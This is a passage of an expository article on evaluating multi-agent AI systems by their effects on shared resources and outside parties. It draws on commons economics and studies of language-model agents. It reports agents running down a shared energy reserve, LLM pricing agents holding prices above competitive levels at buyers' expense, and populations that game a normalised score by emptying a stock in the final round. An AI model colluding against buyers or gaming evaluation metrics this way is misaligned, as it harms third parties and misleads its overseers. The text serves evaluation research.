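# Evaluating multi-agent AI systems by population-level outcomes

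## Why individual scores can hide collective damage

Population-level evaluation tests AI systems that act alongside one another. It measures what happens to the whole group and the surroundings it depends on, not just how well each system does its own job. Much of the theory comes from economics, where researchers worked out decades ago how fishing crews or herders can ruin the waters and pastures they live from, even when each acts sensibly. This kind of evaluation matters for AI because developers now build language models into software that plans, uses tools and acts repeatedly, and several such systems may share the same computing capacity, energy or network.

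An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions over time on behalf of a person or organisation, its *principal*. For example, a program that buys electricity for a household every evening is an agent, and the household is its principal. The *population* is all the agents that act on the same shared environment during the test. Evaluators mostly use *individual metrics*, which are scores computed from one agent's own results, such as the money it saved or the share of its tasks that it finished. A *population-level outcome* is a property of the group or its environment, such as the agents' total gains, the inequality between them or the amount of a resource that remains. Agents can get high individual scores even when the population-level outcome is very bad.

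### What agent evaluations usually record

Most agent tests examine one system at a time. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) describes GAIA and AgentBench, two established sets of tasks for agents, as centred on the model, meaning that the tester holds the surrounding software fixed, runs a model through the tasks and reports how many it got right. Other tests follow the whole course of an agent's work. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these increasingly record whether the agent completed the task, used its tools correctly, took an efficient path, recovered from errors and kept to its constraints. It also proposes separate safety measures, under which an agent that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20 per cent or more receives the lowest safety band, whatever its other safety results.

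An unsafe-action rate will detect an agent that deletes a customer's files, but it is much less effective when the harm comes from many actions combined. Reviewers judge each action in the log separately. If each action takes a small amount from a supply that could easily bear that loss, every action passes, even if together they exhaust it.

Testers also score groups of agents. MASEval, a software library, evaluates the whole system, including the agents, the framework that connects them and the logic that coordinates them. Emde and colleagues ran three models in three frameworks on three benchmarks and found that the choice of framework affected results about as much as the choice among models of similar capability. A score for the model alone therefore leaves out the framework's effect. One benchmark measured how many of its goals a team reached on business tasks such as travel. Another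 measured how often an agent withstood attacks from a second agent in conversation, and the third measured completion of research tasks and performance in bargaining.

These are useful things to know about a team, but they concern the job the tester set, and a team can do that job in a way that harms others. Suppose a team of agents arranges business trips and, to be safe, holds seats on four flights for each traveller until the itinerary is final. The team reaches every goal and its log contains no errors, but people who book by other means find the flights full. Economists call this an *externality*, which here means an effect of an agent's action on others that the agent's own score does not record. Scoring the whole team instead of each agent includes effects on teammates, provided they affect the task. It still leaves out the effects on other travellers and on a rival company's team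 that wanted the same seats.

### A fishery with five agents

A *shared resource*, or commons, is something many agents use, where one agent's use leaves less for the others. The *stock* is the amount left at a given time. Fish are the textbook example, but the fishery described next is invented, and its figures come from simple arithmetic, not from a study.

Suppose five agents, each working for a different owner, share a fishery for 12 months. It starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents take their catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to a ceiling of 100 tons. Each agent's score is the number of tons it catches. If the agents' requests add up to more than the remaining stock, each gets the same fraction of its request.

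Five restrained agents each take 10 tons a month from a fishery of 100 tons. The remaining 50 tons double, which restores the stock to 100. They can repeat this indefinitely, and after a year each has landed 120 tons. Five greedy agents each try to take 12 tons a month. ("Greedy" and "restrained" describe the size of the catch, not the motive.) Their 60 tons in the first month leave 40, which grow to 80. Another 60 leave 20, which grow to 40. In the third month they take all 40 tons, 8 each, and leave nothing to regrow. Each greedy agent has landed 32 tons and catches nothing for the other nine months.

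| Population | Catch per agent after 2 months | Catch per agent after 12 months | Group total after 12 months | Stock after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents that take 10 | 20 | 120 | 600 | 100 |
| Five agents that take 12 | 24 | 32 | 160 | 0 |
| One agent that takes 20, four that take 10 | 40 for the one, 20 for each of the four | 53.3 for the one, 26.7 for each of the four | 160 | 0 |

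The classic explanation for why an agent would take 12 tons comes from Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from it, a gain of nearly +1. The animal also overgrazes the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, and so does everyone else. The fishery has the same structure. Once fewer than 50 tons remain after the catch, a ton left in the water becomes two tons next month. If five agents share those two tons equally, the agent that left the ton gets back only 0.4 tons, a net loss of 0.6 tons if it looks only one month ahead.

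A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by an action that leaves all of them worse off if they all take it. The fishery is a social dilemma in any single month, because an agent always lands more that month by asking for 12 tons than by asking for 10. Over the whole year, the better choice depends on what the other agents do. If the other four keep to 10, an agent that takes 12 helps to empty the fishery in month 5 and ends with 57.2 tons, far below the 120 it would have landed by also keeping to 10. A far-sighted agent therefore has no reason to take 12 when the others show restraint. But if the other four take 12, the agent lands 29 tons by keeping to 10 and 32 by joining them.

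An agent's return thus depends partly on the other agents. An agent that takes 10 tons a month collects 120 tons if the others do the same, 47.7 if one of them takes 12 a month, and 26.7 if one takes 20. An evaluator who reports any of these figures as the agent's quality ignores the other agents' behavior, which largely determined the result.

### Tests that stop too soon

After two months, each greedy agent has caught 24 tons and each restrained agent has caught 20. The group totals give the same ranking, 120 tons against 100. At the end of month 3, the greedy agents are still ahead, with 32 tons each against 30, although they have no fish left. The restrained agents overtake them only in month 4. An evaluator with a budget for three months of simulation would therefore choose the population that had just destroyed the fishery, whether they compared individual or collective catch. The warning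 sign appears much earlier in the fish stock, which after the first month's regrowth is 80 tons for the greedy population and 100 tons for the restrained one.

Something similar has happened with language models. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of one model in charge of four electricity users that also generate some of their own power. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours at night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25, leaving a shortfall of 2.75, or 11 for all four. They could cover the shortfall from a shared reserve, which refilled like a fish stock, fastest when half full. When requests exceeded what the reserve held, the simulation cut them all by the same proportion. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own supply going and a warning that heavy use could reduce what the whole group had later, but no request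 to cooperate.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 and, in the main series, varied only how fast the reserve refilled. Each model had ten *runs*, or complete 24-round simulations, per setting. As long as the reserve could replace 11 kilowatt-hours a round, all three models on average kept it at or above its most productive level. In the harshest setting, it could replace at most 9.17, and all three ran it down. The average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, which a four-round test would not have reached. After that, the agents had to rely more on the outside grid.

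The result is telling because the requests were so ordinary. Over the first 12 rounds in that setting, they averaged 1.21 times the most the reserve could replace, or about 11 kilowatt-hours, which is almost exactly the users' normal shortfall. The average varied by model from 1.04 to 1.48 times, so at least one model did ask for clearly more than the shortfall. A reviewer who read the requests one at a time would mostly have seen agents covering their night-time demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that tests of isolated responses would miss the failure, and their calculations showed that the agents had a way to preserve the reserve at every point.

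This is one stylised environment, and two of the three models are lightweight versions of their families, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. But the same researchers report that most groups of language-model agents also failed to preserve a renewable resource in GovSim, an earlier simulation. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) had already found in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, using agents that learn by trial and error, that individual rewards alone did not reveal the state of the system.

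### The top of the ranking

Suppose instead that one agent takes 20 tons a month while the other four take 10 each. The total is 60, as in the greedy population, so the stock again falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second. In month 3 the agents request 60 tons but only 40 remain, so each gets two thirds of its request, which is 13.3 tons for the large taker and 6.7 for each of the others. The large taker ends the year with 53.3 tons and the others with 26.7 each.

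The overfishing agent scores twice as high as the others on a leaderboard. But it has also wrecked the fishery and lowered its own total, since it would have ended with 120 if it had taken 10 like the rest. The ranking cannot show this because it compares agents within a single run, where they all fish the same shrinking stock, and leaves out the run in which every agent does better.

Acting on the ranking makes the mistake worse. If a developer keeps only the best performer, or customers all switch to the agent with the highest catch, the population becomes five agents that take 20 tons each. Together they land all 100 tons in the first month, so each ends the year with 20 tons, less than the lowest-ranked agent had before the selection.

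Hardin described much the same sequence in people. In a later entry for Econlib, an online library of economics, he imagined a commons full of angels and one "nonangel", who gains an advantage by pursuing his own interest. Some of the angels then notice that they are losing and start to grab their share. With AI agents, this second stage can happen without any agent changing its behaviour, because a developer can bring it about by choosing which agents to copy.

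Ranking agents within a group is useful when the agents do not affect one another, or when the question is only which of them can catch more fish when told to. It is a mistake to use the ranking to choose which agent to deploy in large numbers.

### Losses that appear in no score

A long enough test will eventually reveal damage in the agents' catches if the agents themselves suffer from it, as they do in the cases so far. But the damage can also fall on others who fish after the test ends. Suppose the five restrained agents land 10 tons each a month for 11 months, as before, but in month 12 they take all 100 tons in the water, 20 tons each. Every agent now ends with 130 tons instead of 120, the group total rises from 600 to 650, and the ranking within the group stays the same. This population is better by every catch figure over the full test, but it leaves nothing for anyone who hoped to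 fish in month 13, while the original restrained population would have left a full stock.

A longer test would catch that manoeuvre, or at least delay it to a later final month, but it would still miss harm to people who never fish. Hardin pointed out that users can also damage a commons by putting in waste such as sewage or fumes, because each polluter's share of the cost of the waste is less than the cost of cleaning it up. Suppose the five restrained agents clean their catch at sea and let the waste drift onto a village beach. Their catches stay at 120 tons each for the year, and the stock stays at 100. The results would not show the damage to the village, because it has no agent or score in the test.

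Researchers can design an experiment so that the population that depletes a resource also suffers the later effects. Partly for this reason, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues filled each population with copies of a single model, which makes it easy to see the result as self-defeating. In a deployed population, the harm may fall on others, so a lack of complaints from the agents' own principals is weak evidence that nobody has lost anything.

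### Gordon, Hardin and Ostrom

The economics behind these examples predates Hardin's pasture example. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that the problems of overfishing show that the sea yields no *rent*, meaning no surplus over the cost of fishing. According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024), he had surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in Canada in the summer of 1951 and found that landings had not risen in years, while the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown a great deal.

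His explanation is that a fisherman deciding whether to join looks at the average catch he can expect. He adds less than that to the total, because his fishing lowers everybody else's catch. Fishermen keep joining until the average catch only just covers the cost of going out, which leaves no surplus.

Gordon put this into a few equations. Let P be the fish population, E the fishing effort, L the catch, C the cost and R what the fishermen have left over, with a, b, c and q as constants:

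P = a − bL

L = cEP

C = qE

R = L − C

Substituting the first equation into the second gives L = acE / (1 + bcE), so each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. If the first unit of effort brings in four times its cost (ac = 4q), a single owner who wants the largest R stops at bcE = 1, while open entry continues until R is zero, at bcE = 3. Open entry therefore uses three times the effort to land one and a half times the fish, and the surplus falls from a/(4b) to zero. In this model, a quarter of the original fish population remains under open entry, compared with half under the single owner. The collective damage Gordon describes is mostly wasted effort, so an evaluator who only checked whether the resource still existed would underrate it.

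Hardin made the argument famous and much starker, predicting ruin for everyone. He does not mention Gordon, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note, although economists usually credit Gordon and Anthony Scott with first stating the modern theory. Hardin saw two ways to avoid ruin, private property and coercion that the people affected had agreed on. In the Econlib entry, he limited his claim that ruin is inevitable to an "unmanaged commons".

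People quite often manage a commons by themselves, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying the evidence. *Revisiting the Commons*, which Ostrom, Burger and colleagues published in 1999, three decades after Hardin, concluded that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable". One of its cases is the grassland where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Russia and China had imposed state-owned collectives, and China later divided the pasture among households, while Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group ownership and seasonal movements. About three quarters of the Russian part had degraded and more than a third of the Chinese part, but only a tenth of the Mongolian. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the three countries differ in more than their property rules.

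The evidence from irrigation in Nepal is firmer. Farmers who ran canals of mud, stone and wood under their own rules grew more crops on the same amount of land than farmers on government systems built with concrete and steel. Less water reached the far end of the canal in government-owned systems, even after researchers controlled for system size, the slope of the land, income differences among farmers and other water sources. At Chiregad, the government replaced five farmer-owned systems with one modern system, which never consistently delivered water to more than two of the villages.

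Like Hardin, Ostrom and colleagues expect a valuable resource to degrade where nobody enforces any rules about access. But in the field and in laboratory experiments, the outcome changes when people can talk to one another, punish those who take too much and make new rules. It also helps if they know the condition of the resource and depend on it for their living.

Evaluators therefore need to measure collapse in each population rather than assume it, and to attribute the result to both the agents and the options they had. The four agents at the energy reserve could see its level, but they could not communicate, trade or observe one another's withdrawals. Their failure is evidence about language models under those conditions. Whether the same models would have saved the reserve if they could talk to and punish one another is a separate question, and evidence from human groups gives some reason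 to ask it.

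## Deciding which population, resource and affected parties to count

Every result in the fishery depended on what the count included. The catch figures left out the village beach and everything after month 12. An evaluator therefore has to set the *boundary* before running anything, by deciding which agents, surroundings and people the result will cover, and for how long.

### Drawing the boundary

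Starting from the resource and working back to the agents is safest, because developers naturally start with their own product. Suppose one developer supplies three of the five fishing agents and simulates only those three, each taking 10 tons a month. They leave 70 of the 100 tons, the stock refills every month, and each agent lands 120 tons in the year. In the real fishery, the other two agents take 15 tons each per month, which brings the total to 60 tons. The fish run out in month 3, and the developer's agents end with 26.7 tons each. The population has to include every agent that draws on the same stock, whoever built it, and the simulation also has to include the people who fish without an agent.

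The limits of an evaluator's authority are a poor guide to whom to count. The other two fishing agents, for example, deplete the fish whether or not the developer has any say over them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. They warn that interactions between agents can cause failures beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. Their distinctions are more useful for deciding who could act on a bad result than for deciding whom to count.

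The evaluator next identifies the *state variables*, the quantities that describe the condition of the environment and carry over from one moment to the next. To find them, the evaluator can ask what each action available to an agent changes that somebody else will later encounter. Catching a fish changes the stock, and cleaning it at sea changes the amount of waste on the beach. The fishery therefore has at least two state variables, although the original simulation tracked only one.

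The affected parties are those whose situation depends on how the agents behave. They usually include the agents' principals, other users of the resource, the people who maintain it and the people who will need it later. Of these, only the principals are sure to have an agent in the test.

The period must be long enough for the slowest important variable to respond, and the evaluator also has to decide what happens at the end. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies for several games, including one in which players harvest a renewable stock for 20 rounds. The researchers rescale the group's total harvest so that the lowest possible total scores 0 and the highest scores 1. A group gets the highest score by showing restraint for 19 rounds and then emptying the stock in the last round, as in month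 12 of the fishery. By the game's formulas, a group that shows restraint in all 20 rounds scores only about 0.95, so an evaluator should report the final stock beside the score.

### What to measure for each kind of harm

When agents deplete a resource, an evaluator needs to track how much is left. Congestion can cause harm during the day even though the resource may be intact at the end of it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. By evening the cancelled tables are free again and the assistant has succeeded at its task, but people who called in the afternoon couldn't book those tables. An evaluator would therefore need to record refusals and waiting times throughout the day, including those of people without assistants.

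When agents collude, they cooperate in ways that harm outsiders. The agents' own results will look good, so the evaluator has to measure what the outsiders lose.

Declining information quality is harder to measure. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes research at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems on "collective quality deterioration", in which agents adapt to or train on one another's outputs and the information in the whole system can get worse. To detect this, the evaluator needs a standard from outside the population, such as a fixed set of questions with answers that people have checked, put to the system at regular intervals. Counting documents would not reveal the decline, because their number may grow as their quality falls.Agreement among the agents is also unreliable, because they may have copied the same mistake.

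### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. *Conflict* occurs when agents with partly different goals end up off the *Pareto frontier*, meaning another outcome would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, usually secret and harmful to a third party.

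Their example of miscoordination is a simulation with two driving models. The researchers trained one on American conventions, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed the convention it had learned, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

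The taxonomy is most useful for interpreting the agents' total return. A higher total is normally good if people want the agents to cooperate, but it may be a warning sign if the agents are supposed to compete. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to diminish as AI systems become more capable, while conflict and collusion may get worse. That is a reason to repeat tests for conflict and collusion with each new generation of models.

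The taxonomy is much less helpful for deciding whom to count. Its definition of conflict compares outcomes for the agents alone, and Hammond and colleagues define "welfare" as how far a group of agents achieves its objectives. In the fishery over 12 months, the restrained population is off the Pareto frontier because all five agents could have landed more by emptying the water in the last month, so its result counts as conflict. The population that left no fish is on the frontier and passes. Adding the people who want to fish in month 13 reverses this, but the taxonomy does not require the evaluator to add them.

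Hammond and colleagues do not count declining information quality among the three failures either. They discuss the spread of errors under network effects, one of seven risk factors that can lead to a failure. An evaluator would do better to list the parties and state variables first and then use the taxonomy to ask whether cooperation among these agents is desirable.

### Pricing agents and the buyers they leave out

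In a market, the agents' total return can rise when the overall outcome gets worse. If sellers' pricing agents all charge more, each may earn more, and an evaluator who adds up only their profits will record an improvement, even though the extra profit comes from buyers paying higher prices.

The best-known experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated sellers with similar products set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Each used Q-learning, a form of trial and error in which a program keeps a table of how much profit to expect from each price in each situation. After every round it updates the entry it has just used:

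Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation (the recent prices), a is the price chosen, π is the profit in that round, and s′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is over the prices a′ available in the next round. The learning rate α sets how far new experience replaces the old estimate, and δ sets how much future profit matters. The formula does not include buyers' losses.

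Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters. Prices typically settled well above the competitive level but somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. The competitive level here is the non-cooperative equilibrium of a single round, in which neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, but they learned to punish a price cut with a temporary price war and then return gradually to the old level. The effect weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

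The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which made the danger look remote. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, also cites work in which enough random experimentation by the programs removed the collusion, and finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) weakens the argument about speed because its more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster, though only in some runs.

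Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in essentially the same market. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written for itself. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that its rival was a computer. They tried two wordings of the prompt, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to the monopoly level.

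In February 2026 they repeated the test of that wording with GPT-5.2. The product cost 1 to supply, and its average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The average profit per seller was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly.

These figures describe only the sellers, but Fish and colleagues publish their demand formula, which is enough to work out the other side. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two prices, A = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and B = e^((2 − p₂)/0.25). The first seller sells 100A / (A + B + 1) units per round. For demand of this type, a standard result gives the buyers' surplus, which is the value of what they buy minus what they pay:

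buyers' surplus = 25 × ln(A + B + 1)

| Both sellers' price (rounded) | Profit of the two sellers | Buyers' surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (cost) | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |
| 1.47 (competitive) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

Ranking the rows by the agents' profit reverses the order given by buyers' surplus or by the sum of the two. When the price rises from the competitive to the monopoly level, the sellers gain 22.9 per round and the buyers lose 38.8.

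The two GPT-5.2 agents together earned 54.4. We can't calculate the buyers' exact surplus from the average price because the agents' prices varied, but buyers and sellers together can get at most 117.6 in this market. The buyers therefore got at most 63.2, at least 8.3 less than under competition.

A total that includes every affected party can still hide harm to one of them. Fish and colleagues also tested auctions in which two language-model bidders valued an item equally. When the prompt stressed that lower bids bring higher profits, each bidder made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent when it stressed that higher bids win more often. The auctioneer therefore received 77 per cent of the value under the first prompt and about 99 per cent under the second. The total for all three parties was the same under both prompts because the item was worth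 the same whichever bidder won. An evaluator has to report each party's result separately to show who lost.

An evaluator can measure buyers' loss without deciding whether the agents "colluded", because buyers pay the higher price whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices that rest on a scheme of rewards and punishments, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that prices above the competitive level can have other causes. Fish and colleagues found some evidence of a mechanism. When they reset a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup.

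The latest results are less uniform. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every sale. Of the 28 possible pairings of seven standard learning programs, 25 ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. Language models that saw the full price history and named one price each round kept prices high against copies of themselves. Language models that received a summary and set the odds of charging various prices only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers mixed types of deployment, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other learned to price just below it, and both prices stayed above cost.

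To identify the population tested, the evaluator therefore has to describe what each agent sees and how often it acts, as well as naming the model and the prompt. The period covered also matters, because markets made up only of programs that learn from their own profits took between 100,000 and ten million rounds to settle, and buyers paid too much in the meantime.

Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with any competition. Buyers' own agents may not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learn strategies that exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents. Such an agent could complete every purchase and score perfectly while the buyer overpays, so the evaluator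 should record what the buyer paid and received.

### A service with a daily limit

Willis and colleagues begin with a more ordinary case, in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, call the same online service. The service limits how many requests it will handle, so if too many assistants call it heavily, everyone waits longer. Traffic from aggressive web crawlers has already taken down small code-hosting sites. The assistants have no connection to one another and cannot negotiate, and they act too quickly for their users to approve each request.

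An invented example shows how to draw the boundary. A small team runs a free timetable service with a pool of 12,000 credits that refills each midnight. Each request uses one credit, first come, first served. The users are 100 assistants, which send their requests overnight, and 200 people without assistants, who each make 10 requests during the day.

A sparing assistant makes 80 requests and completes 95 per cent of its user's tasks. An eager one also fetches timetables that its user might want later, makes 115 requests and completes 98 per cent. Tested alone, the eager assistant uses less than 1 per cent of the pool and is plainly the better product. If all 100 assistants are sparing, they use 8,000 credits and leave enough for everybody else. If all are eager, they use 11,500 credits early in the morning. The 200 people then have 500 credits for their 2,000 requests, and the service refuses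 the other 1,500.

| Party | Possible harm | What to record | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistants' users | Late or unfinished tasks | Tasks completed, waiting time | Each day |
| People without an assistant | Refusals, slow answers | Share of requests refused, by hour | Each day |
| The maintainers | Higher bills, time spent managing traffic | Costs, hours worked | Several months |
| Later users | Fees, tighter limits or closure | Who still has access, and on what terms | A year or more |

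The state variables are the credits left, the length of the queue and the maintainers' remaining budget, which change at very different rates. The credits need hourly readings, because an evaluator who checked the pool only just after midnight would find 12,000 credits every time and conclude that nothing was wrong. The budget hardly changes in a day but may run out over a year. To track it without simulating every request, it would be enough to simulate a few typical days in detail and project the cost of that traffic over the year with a much simpler calculation, provided the evaluator states the assumption that traffic stays the same.

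### Reporting two boundaries

A sceptic could object that this list has no natural end. The timetable service also affects its electricity supplier, rival services and perhaps the punctuality of many people in the town. Any cut-off is a choice, and a developer can choose one that makes its product look good.

An evaluator can show how much the choice of boundary matters by reporting the result under a narrow boundary and a wide one. In the fishery, the restrained population beats the greedy one by 600 tons to 160 over 12 months and by 1,200 to 160 over 24, so the verdict is the same for both periods. The population that empties the water in month 12 beats the restrained one by 650 tons to 600 over the first year but loses by 650 to 1,200 over two years, so anyone who recommends it has to explain why the second year should not count.

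The timetable service gives a similar reversal. If only the assistants' users count, eager assistants do better, by 98 per cent to 95. If the other 200 people count too, that gain of three percentage points must be weighed against 1,500 refusals a day. Some readers may still prefer the eager assistants, knowing that these other people lose out.

Two boundaries can still leave out the same affected party. If neither includes the village by the beach, the results will agree and both will be wrong. It helps to ask people outside the project which groups might lose out, and to set the wide boundary before the first run so that nobody can adjust it to suit the outcome.

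An evaluation that counts many affected parties will also nearly always include some who lose, and that alone does not make the outcome bad. For example, when pricing agents compete properly, sellers earn less than they would as a monopoly, as they should in a working market.

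## Measuring the condition of the shared resource

In the fishery, the stock starts shrinking in month 1, but the greedy agents' catches drop only in month 3, when they take the last of the fish. An evaluator who watches only income therefore learns of the damage after it has become permanent.

The energy reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated showed a similar delay. In the harshest setting, it ran empty on average between rounds 14 and 20, long after it had fallen below its most productive level. In that setting, at least 93 per cent of the power that users had to take from the outside grid came in the second half of the run.

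### Stock, regrowth and the shortfall

*Regrowth* is what a resource gains between one harvest and the next, and it depends on how much the users leave. In the fishery, the remaining fish double, up to a ceiling of 100 tons. If the agents leave 20 tons, 20 more grow back. If they leave 50, another 50 grow back, but if they leave 80, there is room for only 20 more. Regrowth is therefore greatest when 50 tons remain. Fisheries scientists call this maximum the *maximum sustainable yield*, because it is the most that people can take every time without running the stock down. Here, S* denotes the stock that produces it.

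Researchers often use a smoother rule, called logistic growth:

regrowth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

S is the stock, K is the largest stock the environment can hold and r is the growth rate. The stock grows slowly when it is small, because there is little of it to reproduce, and when it is near K, because it has little room. The slope of this curve, r(1 − 2S/K), is zero at S* = K/2, where the yield is rK/4. With K = 100, S* is again 50 tons.

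The *shortfall* is the average distance below that level:

shortfall = (1/T) × Σ max(0, S* − Sₜ) / S*

T is the number of periods and Sₜ is the stock left after the harvest in period t. A period counts as 0 if the stock is at or above S*, and as 1 if nothing is left. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this measure the "reserve gap". They adapted it from the stock-status ratio of fisheries science, B/B_MSY, which divides the present biomass by the biomass at maximum sustainable yield. They cite Hilborn and Walters's 1992 textbook on stock assessment for the ratio. A stock at 40 per cent of its most productive level has a ratio of 0.4 and adds 0.6 to the sum. Unlike the ratio, which describes the stock at one moment, the reserve gap covers a whole run.

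The restrained agents leave 50 tons every month, so their shortfall is always 0. The greedy agents do much worse:

| Month | Greedy group: stock after catch | That month's term | Shortfall so far | Catch per greedy agent so far | Catch per restrained agent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 32 | 120 |

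After two months, the greedy group has a shortfall of 0.4 and is still ahead on income.

The *time of first crossing* is the first period in which the stock after harvest falls below S*. For the greedy group that is month 1. The evaluator has to measure the stock after the harvest to detect this crossing on time. At the start of each month, before anyone fishes, the greedy group's stock is 100, 80, 40 and then 0 tons, so those readings don't fall below 50 until month 3.

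Because the shortfall is an average, very different histories can produce the same figure. A group that leaves 25 tons after every catch scores 0.5, as does a group that leaves 50 tons for six months and then takes everything in month 7. If the first group stopped fishing, the lake would be full again in two months, but the second group has no fish left to breed. The lowest and final stock are therefore worth reporting beside the average.

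The shortfall can also shrink because the damage got worse. Suppose heavy fishing ruins the spawning grounds, so that the water can hold only 60 tons of fish instead of 100, a *lasting loss of capacity* of 40 tons. S* falls with capacity, from 50 tons to 30, and a group that leaves 30 tons now scores 0 instead of the 0.4 it would score against the original S*. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues let S* move, so they always report the loss of capacity next to the shortfall. An evaluator can also calculate the shortfall against the original S*.

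A zero shortfall doesn't mean that people are using the resource well, since five agents that never fish also score 0. S* also may not be the stock people want, because it depends only on the growth rule. Divers, for example, might want 90 tons of fish in the water.

### GovSim and its six metrics

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, to test whether groups of language models could sustain a shared stock. Five agents, normally copies of one model, manage the stock for up to 12 months. Each month they decide privately and simultaneously how much to take. The simulation then shows everyone how much each agent took, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language before the stock regrows. Each agent is instructed to earn as much as possible over the long run.

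GovSim's three scenarios use the same mathematics. In the first, the agents fish a lake with the same size, growth rule and number of users as the five-agent fishery. In the second, they send flocks of sheep to a pasture of 100 hectares, where each flock eats one hectare of grass and the remaining grass doubles. In the third, they own factories on a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1 per cent of the river's water. The resource collapses permanently if it falls below 5 units. When agents request more than is available, GovSim hands out single units at random instead of cutting every request by the same fraction.

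Piatti and colleagues argue that no single number can describe such a system, and they report six:

- *Survival time* is the number of months for which the stock stays above the collapse level.
- *Survival rate* is the share of runs that last all 12 months.
- *Total gain* is what an agent collects over the run.
- *Efficiency* is the group's total as a share of what it could have taken sustainably from a full stock, which is 600 tons over 12 months. It cannot exceed 100 per cent.
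- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so that 1 means equal catches.
- *Over-use* is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainable limit at the time.

The researchers' published formula for over-use compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. Taken literally, it would show no over-use by the greedy agents, because a 12-ton catch is far below the 50-ton limit. The researchers probably meant to compare each agent's catch with an equal share of the limit, since they warn factory owners in one prompt about making more than 10 widgets each. The figures below use the equal share.

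Applying the measures to five invented populations shows where their results differ. The "early overfishers" take 16 tons each in month 1 and 4 tons each in every later month. The "final-month sweepers" take 10 tons each per month until month 12, when they empty the lake. In the "unequal" group, one agent takes 30 tons a month and the others take 5 each.

| Population | Survival time | Mean catch per agent | Efficiency | Equality | Over-use | Shortfall | Stock at the end |
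|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 12 | 120 | 100% | 1 | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Greedy | 3 | 32 | 27% | 1 | 100% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Early overfishers | 12 | 60 | 50% | 1 | 8% | 0.60 | 40 |
| Final-month sweepers | 12 | 130 | 100% | 1 | 8% | 0.08 | 0 |
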